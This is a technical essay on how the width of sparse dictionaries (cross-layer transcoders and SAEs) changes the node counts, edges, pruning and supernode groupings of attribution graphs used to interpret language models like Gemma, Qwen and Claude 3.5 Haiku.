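An unpruned attribution graph has one feature node for each feature active at each token position. If $n_t$ features are active at position $t$, counted across all layers, a prompt of $T$ tokens has

$$N_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t \approx T \times L_0$$

feature nodes, with $L_0$ also counted across all layers. The dictionary's width doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the count only if it changes how many features are active per token.

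Width doesn't affect the number of embedding, error or output nodes. The numbers of embedding and error nodes depend only on the length of the prompt and the number of layers, and the output nodes come from the original model's predictions. Hanna and colleagues' library includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has an L0 of 88, and 17 of the model's layers have an MLP, so a ten-token prompt should give about 880 feature nodes, 170 error nodes and 10 embedding nodes. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an L0 of 235, so a prompt of the same length should give about 2,350 feature nodes. L0 is an average over many tokens, so the count for one short prompt could be well above or below these estimates. For per-layer transcoders, researchers often report L0 for a single layer, in which case L0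 in the formula is the sum over all layers.

### How splits and new features change the count

Suppose a broad feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a wider dictionary replaces it with several finer features. If an average of $r$ finer features are active wherever the broad one was, the split changes L0 by $p(r-1)$. A feature for a new concept that occurs on a fraction $q$ of tokens adds $q$ to L0.

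In an exclusive split, $r$ is 1, so the graph for any one prompt still has a single node in that place, but the node can differ between prompts. If a broad feature splits into four equally common ones, two prompts that used to share a node have a one in four chance of still sharing one. A collection of graphs for many prompts will therefore contain more distinct features, even though each graph has the same number of nodes as before.

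Ameisen and colleagues observed something like this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but every candidate was active on only some of them. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT got larger. This is direct evidence that width changes which nodes appear, but it doesn't show whether the splits were exclusive, because several "during" features may have been active on the same prompt.

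An overlapping split has an $r$ above 1 and adds nodes to individual graphs. If three finer features replace one broad feature and all are active on a token, that token gains two nodes. The dictionary may divide some roles more finely than others. In the "DAG" graph, the supernode for saying a word that starts with D contains six features, while the one for saying a word whose second letter is A contains only one. The number of nodes in a group is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

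Features for new concepts add nodes too, but they take over some of the influence that previously came from error nodes. The number of error nodes stays the same, because every layer and position has one regardless of how large the error is. Such features were missing when Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request that the user had disguised with misspellings and random capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Features for garbled text might have helped, but the researchers point out that the prompt was unlike most of the training data, and a wider dictionary trained on the same data might not have had them either.

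Each change has a small effect on L0, but the effects add up in a large dictionary. A feature active on one token in 20,000 adds 0.00005 to L0. A million such features would add 50, more than half the L0 of the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. Features for combinations can lower L0, since one "blue square" feature can replace a colour feature and a shape feature that were both active. Whether L0 rises or falls with width depends on which effect is larger and on how strongly training penalises active features.

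### The size sweep on two models

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs of several widths on the 18-layer model and on Haiku. As width grew, reconstruction error fell on both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model and fell on Haiku. By the formula, wider dictionaries should have left the number of feature nodes in the unpruned graph for a given prompt about the same on the 18-layer model and reduced it on Haiku.

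Comparing the two largest CLTs reveals little about the effect of width, because they imitate different models. The one for Haiku is three times as wide as the other and has a higher L0 and a higher error, which can give the impression that width increases both.

Haiku's L0, the number of active features, fell partly because the researchers raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs. Without that increase, L0 rose with size. For the 18-layer model, they used the same penalty at every size, and L0 stayed about the same. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues fall in between, with an L0 that rose by about a quarter and then levelled off. These results don't establish a general rule for how L0 changes with width. The number of nodes was also to some extent a design choice, since Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early tests at that level had given interpretable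 graphs.

A second confound is the amount of training. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features and lowered the learning rate for larger runs. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model trained on about 3 billion tokens, and the largest on Haiku trained on about 16 billion. Some of the improvement that came with size may therefore be due to longer training, as the researchers acknowledge when they discuss how interpretable the features are.

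Ameisen and colleagues computed average completeness and replacement scores for unpruned graphs on 260 prompts. Both scores improved considerably as the number of features grew, though with diminishing returns, and switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved them more. L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model, so a larger number of feature nodes can't explain the improvement there. About the same number of nodes accounted for more of the computation, and less of the influence came from error nodes.

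### Fixing the number of active features

A TopK transcoder makes it easier to isolate the effect of width. It keeps only the $K$ most active features on each token, instead of penalising active features during training. The researcher sets $K$ in advance, so a prompt of $T$ tokens has $T \times K$ feature nodes at any width.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs of this kind on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their method ranks the features of all layers together, by activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360. They varied the width from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer (about 295,000 to 1.18 million in total). They trained every CLT on 3.2 billion tokens with the same optimisation settings.

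The reconstruction error fell as $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the width per layer, so doubling the width lowered the error by about 11%. A ten-token prompt would have about 3,600 feature nodes at every width in the sweep. In a separate sweep, Zhuo and colleagues held the width at 32,768 per layer and varied $k$, the average number of active features per layer. The error fell as $k^{-0.13}$. According to these two fits, doubling the width reduces the error as much as activating about 2.35 times as many features, without adding any nodes to the graph.

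The active features can change even when their number stays constant. If a wider TopK dictionary has three active features for "digital" where a narrower one had one, two other features must drop out of the top 360 on that token. The graph then shows one part of the computation in more detail and another part in less.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that the effects of width and L0 can't be separated in the results of Ameisen and colleagues, because L0 changes with width. This criticism applies more to the Haiku results than to those for the 18-layer model, where L0 hardly changed and the longer training is the bigger problem. The TopK sweep avoids both problems, but it covers only a fourfold range of widths, and Zhuo and colleagues compared attribution graphs only at the largest width.

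That comparison shows how much the node count can vary at a fixed width. All four CLTs in the table have 32,768 features per layer, and the researchers aimed for 360 active features per token in each. The replacement scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

| Method of limiting active features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
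| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |
| BatchTopK across all layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |

The JumpReLU dictionary's L0 stayed above its target because the penalty faded as L0 approached it. BatchTopK picks the strongest features from a whole batch of tokens during training, then uses a fixed threshold for each feature after training. These thresholds came out too high, so fewer features were active than in training. At the same width, a ten-token prompt would have about 4,520 feature nodes with JumpReLU, 56% more than the 2,890 with BatchTopK. TopK across all layers had the highest replacement score with 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU, so the dictionary with the most nodes did not explain the most.

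The nominal width can overstate how many features a dictionary uses. In the JumpReLU dictionary, 41.2% of the features were dead, meaning that they had not fired on about the last 8.2 million training tokens, compared with about 3% in the TopK dictionaries. Only about 690,000 of the JumpReLU dictionary's 1.18 million features were therefore in use, and the dead ones are unlikely ever to appear in a graph.

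### Pruning a split feature

Most published graphs show only the nodes that survive pruning. Splitting can change the number of these nodes in ways the formula doesn't cover, because pruning ranks each node separately and, by default, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence.

In an invented example, a graph has six nodes, whose shares of the total influence are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The running total reaches 0.8 at the fourth node, so pruning keeps four nodes. A wider dictionary then splits the largest node into four, each with a share of 0.1. The largest share is now 0.2, followed by eight of 0.1, and the running total reaches 0.8 at the seventh node. Pruning therefore keeps seven nodes instead of four, although the computation is the same and the split features have the same combined influence as the node they replaced.

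The split also makes the choice of nodes more arbitrary. Eight nodes each have a share of 0.1, and pruning keeps six of them, depending only on how the software orders ties. The graph could keep all four pieces of the original node, which was the most important one, or lose as many as two.

Exact ties are rare in real graphs, but near-ties seem to be common. The node counts for the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at four thresholds come from one dictionary, so they measure the effect of the threshold and not of width. But they do give a rough idea of how the influence is distributed:

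| Nodes in order of influence | Share of influence they add | Average share per node |
|---|---|---|
| First 27 | 70% | 2.6% |
| Next 28 | 10% | 0.36% |
| Next 82 | 10% | 0.12% |
| Next 99 | 5% | 0.05% |

If one of the top nodes, with a share of 2.6%, split into four equal pieces, each piece would have 0.65%. All four would probably stay in the default graph, which would gain about three nodes. If a node with a share of 0.36% split the same way, each piece would have 0.09% and fall below the cut-off. The feature would disappear from the default graph, even though it was just as important to the model as before. Splitting can therefore add nodes for the strongest parts of a computation while removing weaker parts from the graph.

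Using the same threshold at two widths is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. It is better to prune each graph to the same completeness score before comparing the counts, or to report counts at several thresholds. Even then, the result will depend on how sparse each dictionary was before pruning. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with different L0 values on GPT-2 and found that an intermediate amount of pruning gave the best replacement score for a given final sparsity. They recommend training with an L0 about five to ten times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph, or 100 to 200 for a graph with 20 features per token. They didn't vary the width of the CLTs, so the best ratio may differ for wider dictionaries.

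### Limits on graph size

Software limits can also distort the count. Hanna and colleagues let users limit the number of nodes that their library traces back from, because the number of active features grows linearly with prompt length and the table of connections soon becomes too large. The library's documentation lists a default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes. By the formula, a prompt would exceed this limit at about 85 tokens with an L0 of 88, at 32 tokens with an L0 of 235, and at 21 tokens with an L0 of 360.

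Suppose a researcher traces a 60-token prompt with two dictionaries, a wider one with an L0 of 200 and a narrower one with an L0 of 100. The wider dictionary has 12,000 active features and the narrower one has 6,000. If the graph is limited to 7,500 nodes, the wider dictionary appears to produce only 25% more nodes instead of twice as many.

The effect on the scores depends on how the software treats the remaining features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method for long prompts that starts at the output and repeatedly traces back from the most influential nodes found so far, until it has explored a target number. It counts unexplored nodes as errors, so a replacement score computed from such a graph would be too low for any dictionary that produced more nodes than the target, even if its features explained the computation well. Split features are especially likely to be left out, because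 each piece has less influence than the original feature and is explored later.

Limits on the prompt don't bias a comparison in this way if both dictionaries get the same prompt, but they restrict what researchers can compare. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B, it accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025).

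### Counts for the same prompt at two widths

Researchers already use the number of active features as evidence about models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate the word "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". They counted the active features that represent the anticipated word. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer of these features were active when the model wrongly chose "a" than when it chose "an". Width can't explain this difference, because they used the same transcoders for each model in both cases.

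The comparison between models is less reliable. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had many such features active whether it succeeded or failed, while the smallest models seldom had any. Each model has its own transcoders, and if those for the largest model split "accountant" more finely, it would have more active features for the same concept. Hanna and Ameisen also showed that switching the features off made the models worse at choosing "an", so the counts aren't the only evidence for planning.

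The most direct way to measure the effect of width would be to trace the same prompts with dictionaries of different widths trained on the same model. No published study appears to report node counts from such a test. Ameisen and colleagues published paired graphs, but these compare a CLT with per-layer transcoders, both with 10 million features, so they show the effect of architecture rather than width.

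Hanna and colleagues released two suitable CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features across all layers. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lists 98,000 features per layer for a CLT on this model, which matches the larger one, since Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. The smaller one has about 16,000 per layer. Hanna and colleagues used the larger CLT to trace how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but didn't publish a graph of this prompt from the smaller one. A comparison would need the number of active features before and after pruning. Both CLTs use ReLU, which doesn't fix L0, so a difference in the pruned graphs could come from feature splitting or from a different number of active features.

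Gemma Scope 2, a later collection from Google DeepMind, may allow a cleaner test. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents the collection, which includes CLTs, as a resource for circuit-level analysis. On the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the SAE names give both a width and an L0 category, as in "width_16k_l0_small", and at least some of the collection's per-layer transcoders are named the same way. Researchers could therefore compare transcoders of different widths within the same L0 category, though they would still have to check the exact L0 values.

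Training new dictionaries for this purpose would also be feasible on a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

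## What splitting does to edges and paths

If a source feature splits into $m$ features that are active together, and its target splits into $n$, the one edge between them can become as many as $m \times n$ edges. In the "DAG" graph, the group for "Digital" contains three features and the group for saying a word that starts with D contains six, so up to 18 edges can run between them, where a dictionary with one feature for each role would have one. An exclusive split doesn't multiply edges this way, because a single finer feature replaces the old one and has a single edge to each target.

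### When the parts add up to the original edge

Whether the many edges amount to the same thing as the one edge depends on what the finer features write. For a per-layer transcoder, the weight of an edge is

$$e = a\, d^{\top} J\, g$$

where $a$ is the source's activation, $d$ is its decoder vector and $g$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ combines all the linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the source splits into $m$ parts and the target stays the same, the new edges add up to

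$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i\Big)^{\top} J\, g$$

$J$ comes from the original model, so it doesn't depend on the dictionary's width. The new edges therefore add up to the old one if the parts together write the same vector as the original feature. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its parts' combined output should match its own at every layer before the one where the target reads.

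If the features produced by a split together write something different from the original feature, the difference appears elsewhere in the graph. The local replacement model adds back whatever the transcoder missed, so the features and the error node for a given layer and position always add up to the true MLP output. The edges into a fixed target therefore have the same total at every width, apart from constant bias terms, and the dictionary only affects how that total is divided among the sources. Output nodes are fixed targets because they belong to the original model. Similarly, in the graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues, a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges when there is no transcoder error, and error nodes can make up any shortfall.

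When the target splits instead, each part has its own encoder vector, so the edges into the parts need not add up to the old edge. If the target of an edge of weight 2 splits into three near-copies, each copy could receive an edge of about 2, for a total of about 6, even though the source's output hasn't changed.

The influence scores correct for this by rescaling each node's inputs to sum to 1. Suppose the old target had an influence of 0.6 on the output and drew half its input from the source. The source's influence along this route was then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the target splits into three parts, each with an influence of 0.2 and each drawing half its input from the source, the source's influence is still 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

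### Cancellation

The rescaling works less well when the parts of a source have opposite effects on a target. Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to its target, which gives an edge of 2. The target has one other input, also of 2. The source then splits into two parts with activations of 3 and 1. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Source | Weights | Edges | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Share of target's input |
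|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Two parts with equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Two parts with opposite signs | 0.9, −0.7 | 2.7, −0.7 | 2 | 3.4 | 63% |

The net effect on the target is the same in all three rows. But the influence calculation takes absolute values before rescaling, so in the last row the two parts count for 3.4 out of 5.4. In general, if parts cancel by an amount $c$, their absolute sum exceeds their net effect by $2c$. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. Here this would give the source 2.7 out of 4.7, or 57%, which is closer to the original share but still too high.

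The excess compounds along a path. If cancellation raises the share from 50% to 63% at each step of a three-step chain, the influence along the whole chain doubles from 12.5% to 25%, even though the net effects do not change.

Cancellation can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. If the target's other input comes from an error node, the share of its input attributed to features rises from 50% to 63%, although features explain no more of its net input than before. Error nodes aren't inflated in the same way, because there is only one for each layer and position, and opposite contributions inside it cancel before the software takes the absolute value. In the size sweep by Ameisen and colleagues, completeness and replacement scores rose with width. Cancellation could account for some of that rise, but no published result shows how much.

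When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If pruning removes both parts in the example, the error node's edge increases by 2.7 − 0.7 = 2, so the cancellation no longer affects the score. If it removes only the weaker part, the other part keeps its edge of 2.7 while the error node's edge changes by −0.7.

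The absolute value of an edge is a fair measure of a single part's importance. Switching off the part with the edge of 2.7 lowers the target's input by 2.7, and switching off the other part raises it by 0.7. Adding the two absolute values overstates only the pair's combined effect. Influence seems to work well for individual nodes. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that a node's influence predicted the effect of switching it off better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

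It is unknown how often split features cancel each other. Ameisen and colleagues report that features often affect one another through several paths of different lengths or even different signs, so opposing contributions occur in real graphs. The three "Digital" features, however, all have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. Published groups like this one are unlikely to show cancellation, because the researchers generally preferred to group nodes whose downstream effects had the same sign. A better check would be to divide the absolute sum of a set of edges by the size of their net sum. This ratio is 1 when nothing cancels and 1.7 in the last row of the table.

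### How pruning loses small edges

Pruning ranks each edge separately, so it can remove the edges of a split feature even when it keeps the nodes. If the source feature splits into three parts and the target into four, one edge becomes twelve, each with about a twelfth of the original score.

Suppose one connection accounts for 1.8% of the total edge score in a graph, which would probably make it one of the strongest edges. If splitting divides it into twelve edges of 0.15% each, and every other edge scores at least 0.2%, those twelve rank last. The default threshold of 98% then removes all of them, and the graph shows no connection between the two groups.

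The threshold limits how much can disappear like this, because the removed edges can account for at most 2% of the total score. A connection worth 4% would keep at least half its weight. Hanna and Ameisen also use a 98% threshold, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to memory in AI agents, uses 95%. At 95%, a connection worth up to 5% could disappear entirely.

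Most edges have very little weight, so the strongest ones have some protection from pruning when they split. Node pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, which should cut the number of edges roughly a hundredfold. The overall cut is about 500-fold, so edge pruning removes about four fifths of the edges that remain after node pruning. The edges it removes account for only 2% of the score, so the average surviving edge scores about 200 times as high as the average removed one. A typical strong edge could therefore split into a dozen pieces and still survive pruning, but an edge just above the cut-off could not.

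Other ways of simplifying a graph offer less protection. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes every edge whose absolute weight falls below a fixed value. With a cut-off of 0.6, the edge of 2 in the earlier example would survive, and so would the edges of 2.7 and −0.7. If the source split into edges of 1.5 and 0.5, the second would be removed, and if it split into four edges of 0.5, all four would be removed. A fixed cut-off sets no limit on the total weight that can be lost, and it favours larger edges that partly cancel over smaller edges that add up to the same total.

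Dunefsky and colleagues search for whole paths by extending the strongest ones a step at a time and keeping only the top $N$ at each length. Splitting multiplies paths even faster than edges. If each of the three features on a path splits into two equal parts, the path becomes eight paths, each with an eighth of the attribution. Suppose the original path had an attribution of 8 and four others had 2 each. A search that keeps four paths would have ranked the original first, but after the split it could discard all eight parts, which have 1 each, and keep the four other paths.

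Analysts would struggle with small edges even without pruning. Ameisen and colleagues note that each feature receives small inputs from many other features, which makes it hard to summarise what activated it. A wider dictionary could make this worse by dividing one recognisable cause into several weaker ones.

### Absorption moves the path

When a specific feature absorbs some of a general feature's cases, the path through the graph moves from the general feature to the specific one. The vectors from the proof by Chanin and colleagues show how. The general feature has the decoder vector $p$ and an activation of $1-\delta$, while the specific one has the decoder vector $d + \delta p$ and an activation of 1. If a later feature reads only the direction $p$, with a weight of 1, its two incoming edges are

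$$e_{\text{general}} = 1 - \delta, \qquad e_{\text{specific}} = \delta$$

The later feature always receives a total of 1. With no absorption, the general feature supplies all of it. At $\delta = 0.5$, the general and specific features each supply half, and at $\delta = 1$ the general feature is inactive and has no node in the graph. If transcoders behave like the Gemma Scope SAEs, where absorption was more common in wider dictionaries, weight should shift towards specific features as width grows.

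For example, a model might use the same first-letter information to spell "short" and "snake". If the dictionary has absorption, the graph for "snake" could show a path through a "starts with S" feature, while the graph for "short" shows a path through a feature for that word alone. Someone comparing the two graphs might conclude that the model treats "short" as a special case. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so a reader can't tell from the graph for "short" that a general feature would usually have been there. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same problem with a feature for U.S. cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles.

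Ordinary splitting can also make the last step of a path differ between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues report that in the "during" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the CLT with 300,000 features had a "say 'during'" feature that was active on six of the twelve prompts. In the CLT with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. So the final edge into the output would often start at a different node on each prompt, even if the model's last step was the same.

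### Paths that used to end at an error node

A feature for a new concept can extend a path instead of dividing it. Backward tracing stops at an error node, which has no incoming edges. If a wider dictionary has a feature for what the error node contained, the path can continue through that feature's incoming edges towards the prompt.

Suppose a target receives 2 units of input from features, all traceable to the prompt, and 2 from an error node, so half its input is traceable. In a wider dictionary, a new feature supplies 1.5 of the error node's 2 units, leaving 0.5. If the new feature gets 80% of its input from tokens and the rest from earlier error nodes, the traceable fraction of the target's input rises to 0.5 + (1.5/4) × 0.8 = 0.8.

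A single missing feature can make everything earlier in a long chain hard to trace, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking." They list larger replacement models and more training data among the possible remedies. The problem is common, and Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

A wider dictionary could raise the average path length by filling such gaps and so explaining more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues average only over paths that run from the prompt's tokens to the output, so a path that ends at an error node doesn't count. When a new feature connects that path to the tokens, the whole path enters the average, and it is likely to be one of the longer ones.

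### Counting edges at different widths

No published study appears to report how the number of edges, their density or the average path length changes with width. Ameisen and colleagues compared path lengths for a CLT with 10 million features, per-layer transcoders with the same number, and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. They used only one width for each type of dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of width. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, a library for training CLTs and tracing graphs with them. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but don't compare graphs from dictionaries of different widths.

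The number of edges in an unpruned graph would be a poor measure of splitting, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of active features (L0), whatever the dictionary's width. If L0 stays constant as the dictionary grows, so does the number of possible edges. If L0 rises by a quarter, as it did in the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, the number of possible edges rises by about 56%.

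Comparing the edges into the output nodes would be more useful, because their weights sum to the same total at every width. Researchers could count how many edges it takes to reach, say, 90% of the absolute weight, and check how much of that weight cancels out. If splitting spreads the same contribution over more features, the edge count should rise with width.

Parallel edges can have causes other than splitting. Draye and colleagues attribute part of the redundancy in attribution graphs to similar features that appear in several layers, which can happen at any width. The model itself may also use several routes. For example, to predict a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features specific to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has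 split a single one.

### Predictions and the real model

Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs of different sizes to test how well the local replacement model predicts the real model's response to a perturbation. They applied the same small perturbation to the residual stream of both models at one token position. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones, then compared the resulting changes between the two models.

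One layer after the perturbation, the changes agreed reasonably well, with a cosine similarity (agreement in direction) of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over several layers.

CLT size had little effect on how well the CLTs predicted the direction of changes, although the largest were slightly worse. Larger CLTs were more clearly worse at predicting the size of changes, which could be badly wrong after several layers. This is the most direct evidence that a wider dictionary can have a drawback even while it improves reconstruction. The resulting graph may account for more of the computation on a prompt but give a less accurate estimate of how strongly a change would affect later layers.

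Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the errors in magnitude. The real model rescales its activations at each layer according to their current size, which can dampen a large change. The local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the original run, so it lacks this dampening. This could explain the magnitude errors in general, but it doesn't by itself explain why larger CLTs do worse, since CLTs of every size have the same limitation.

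Splitting might contribute to the difference. A perturbation can activate features in the local replacement model that were inactive on the original prompt. Suppose a small CLT has one feature for "digital", while a large one has four narrower features that are rarely active together. A perturbation towards the general concept could push all four over their thresholds at once. Each would write the shared part of the concept, so the model would receive it four times. Ameisen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

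The test has several limits. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models, so the test misses any effect a perturbation has through changing where the model attends. They used three kinds of perturbation: changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, and adding a random direction. They consider the first the most realistic, because a random direction may have little effect on the model and an encoder vector is what the replacement model is most sensitive to. The normalised error depends on the size of the perturbation. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

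Interventions in the researchers' case studies usually had the expected effects despite the poor accuracy over many layers, because those interventions were easier to get right. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked mainly whether the effects went in the predicted direction, and used the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

Interventions are also a weak test of direct edges. When attention is frozen, the linear calculation behind an edge almost guarantees that changing the source will change the target as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard indirect effects as the real test, such as whether suppressing A reduces C when A excites B and B excites C. To test whether graphs from two dictionary widths describe the model equally well, researchers would have to follow the effects of each intervention at least two steps downstream.

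## How split features are grouped into supernodes

Researchers couldn't match two graphs node by node if the graphs came from different dictionaries, because each dictionary has its own features. They would first need to group the features that play the same role into supernodes, and then compare the supernodes. They have mostly done this by hand. Three recent methods group features automatically. One compares the tokens on which features are active, another compares what drives the features and what they affect, and the third compares written descriptions of the features.

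### Grouping by hand

An analyst starts with a pruned graph and inspects its features one at a time. The useful evidence includes the texts that activate a feature most strongly, the output tokens that it promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues put features in the same supernode if they are similar in at least one of these ways:

- they are active in similar contexts;
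- they have similar relationships to the token embeddings or similar effects on the logits;
- they have similar incoming or outgoing edges.

Analysts choose which kind of similarity to group features by based on the claim they want to make about the prompt. The "Digital" features have similar contexts and similar outgoing edges, but other groups are looser. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name and features for other celebrities. It also contains polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". These features have little in common elsewhere, but on this prompt they all carry information about who Jordan is.

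Ameisen and colleagues also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect downstream nodes with the same sign. If one member raised the activation of a later feature and another lowered it, a single arrow from the group would hide the conflict, and suppressing the whole group would mix the two effects.

Researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Their examples suggest that this is because a clustering algorithm applies one measure of similarity to every feature, while an analyst may group some features by the word they respond to and others by the word they promote.

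Manual grouping is hard to reproduce because analysts can choose their own criteria. An analyst who expects to find a certain circuit can choose whichever criterion makes it appear. Ameisen and colleagues describe the manual step as labour-intensive and likely to lose information, and reported times range from one to two hours per graph.

Interventions offer some check on arbitrary grouping. For the "DAG" prompt, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation and measured the total activation of each other supernode as a fraction of its original value. Suppressing the group for a word also suppressed the group for that word's first letter, as the graph predicted. Both the "Digital" and "Analytics" groups affected the group for saying "DA". But this tests each group as a whole, so an analyst could add or remove a weak feature without changing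 the result much.

### Edges between supernodes

A grouped graph also needs a weight for each connection between groups. The edges in an attribution graph are linear, so the simplest choice is to add them up. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$,

$$E_{S \to T} = \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in T} e_{s \to t}$$

where $e_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the edge from member $s$ to member $t$. In the "DAG" graph, this would combine the 18 possible edges between "Digital" and the features for saying a word that starts with D into one.

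The sum keeps the signs of the edges, so it avoids the problem of cancellation within a source group. But it still depends on how finely the dictionary divides the target, because each near-copy of a split target can receive a full edge.

A weight based on shares of input removes this dependence in simple cases. One possible definition is

$$W_{S \to T} = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{I_t}{\sum_{u \in T} I_u} \cdot \frac{\left|\sum_{s \in S} e_{s \to t}\right|}{\sum_{G \neq T} \left|\sum_{s \in G} e_{s \to t}\right|}$$

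Here $I_t$ is the logit influence of target member $t$, and $G$ runs over every group outside $T$, counting each ungrouped node as its own group. The first fraction makes influential members count for more in the average, and the second is the share of $t$'s outside input that comes from $S$. If three equally influential near-copies each get half their outside input from $S$, the group's weight is 0.5, the same as for a single target that gets half its outside input from $S$.

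This definition leaves out edges between members of $T$. Such edges should be common, since analysts prefer to group features that promote each other, but they don't show what first activated the group.

Grouping can also create loops. Suppose one supernode has members at layers 3 and 9 and another has a member at layer 6. The first can then feed the second and also receive input from it, although information in the model only moves forward. The formula for logit influence relies on every path having finite length, so it is safer to calculate influence on the original graph and then sum it by group.

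### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

A feature's role is often unclear from its activation on a single prompt. A feature that is active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" could respond to the word "is" in general, or it could help the model produce the next word. Birardi and Paulo (2026) distinguish such cases in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* by testing each feature on several related prompts.

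The method starts with a graph from Neuronpedia and keeps the most influential features, usually 200 to 700, that together account for 95% of the total influence. A language model then lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The probes keep much of the original prompt's sentence structure but vary its content.

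The next step measures every feature's activation on every token of the probes. Seven summary numbers describe the resulting pattern, including how often the feature peaks on the same token and how often that token is a function word such as "is" or "the". Fixed rules then assign the feature to the first role that fits:

1. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, detects that word.
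2. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks almost entirely on function words promotes a nearby content word, and gets a name such as "Say (Austin)".
3. A feature with diffuse activation across the whole prompt represents a relationship or general context.
4. Most of the remaining features represent a broader concept that spans several content words.

For the second role, the software looks within seven tokens of the function word for a content word to name the feature after. For example, one layer-20 feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt. In the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the software named it "Say (capital)".

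Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Each feature is named separately, so a concept can have one feature or ten and still produce one supernode. This works well for split features as long as the finer features respond to the probes, but a feature that is active only in a narrow context might not respond to any of them. The rules for assigning roles seem fairly stable, since moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

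The procedure takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one Nvidia L4 graphics card, including the time to generate the graph. Birardi and Paulo tested it on Gemma 2 2B with the CLT that has about 2.5 million features across all layers.

Their main test checks whether the groups can redirect the model's answer. To change the answer for one US state into the answer for another, they suppressed the first state's groups and amplified the second state's. The three concepts in each of these prompts are the city, the state and the capital. They made similar swaps for authors of books, founders of companies and painters. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained at least the beginning of the intended answer.

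| Domain | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
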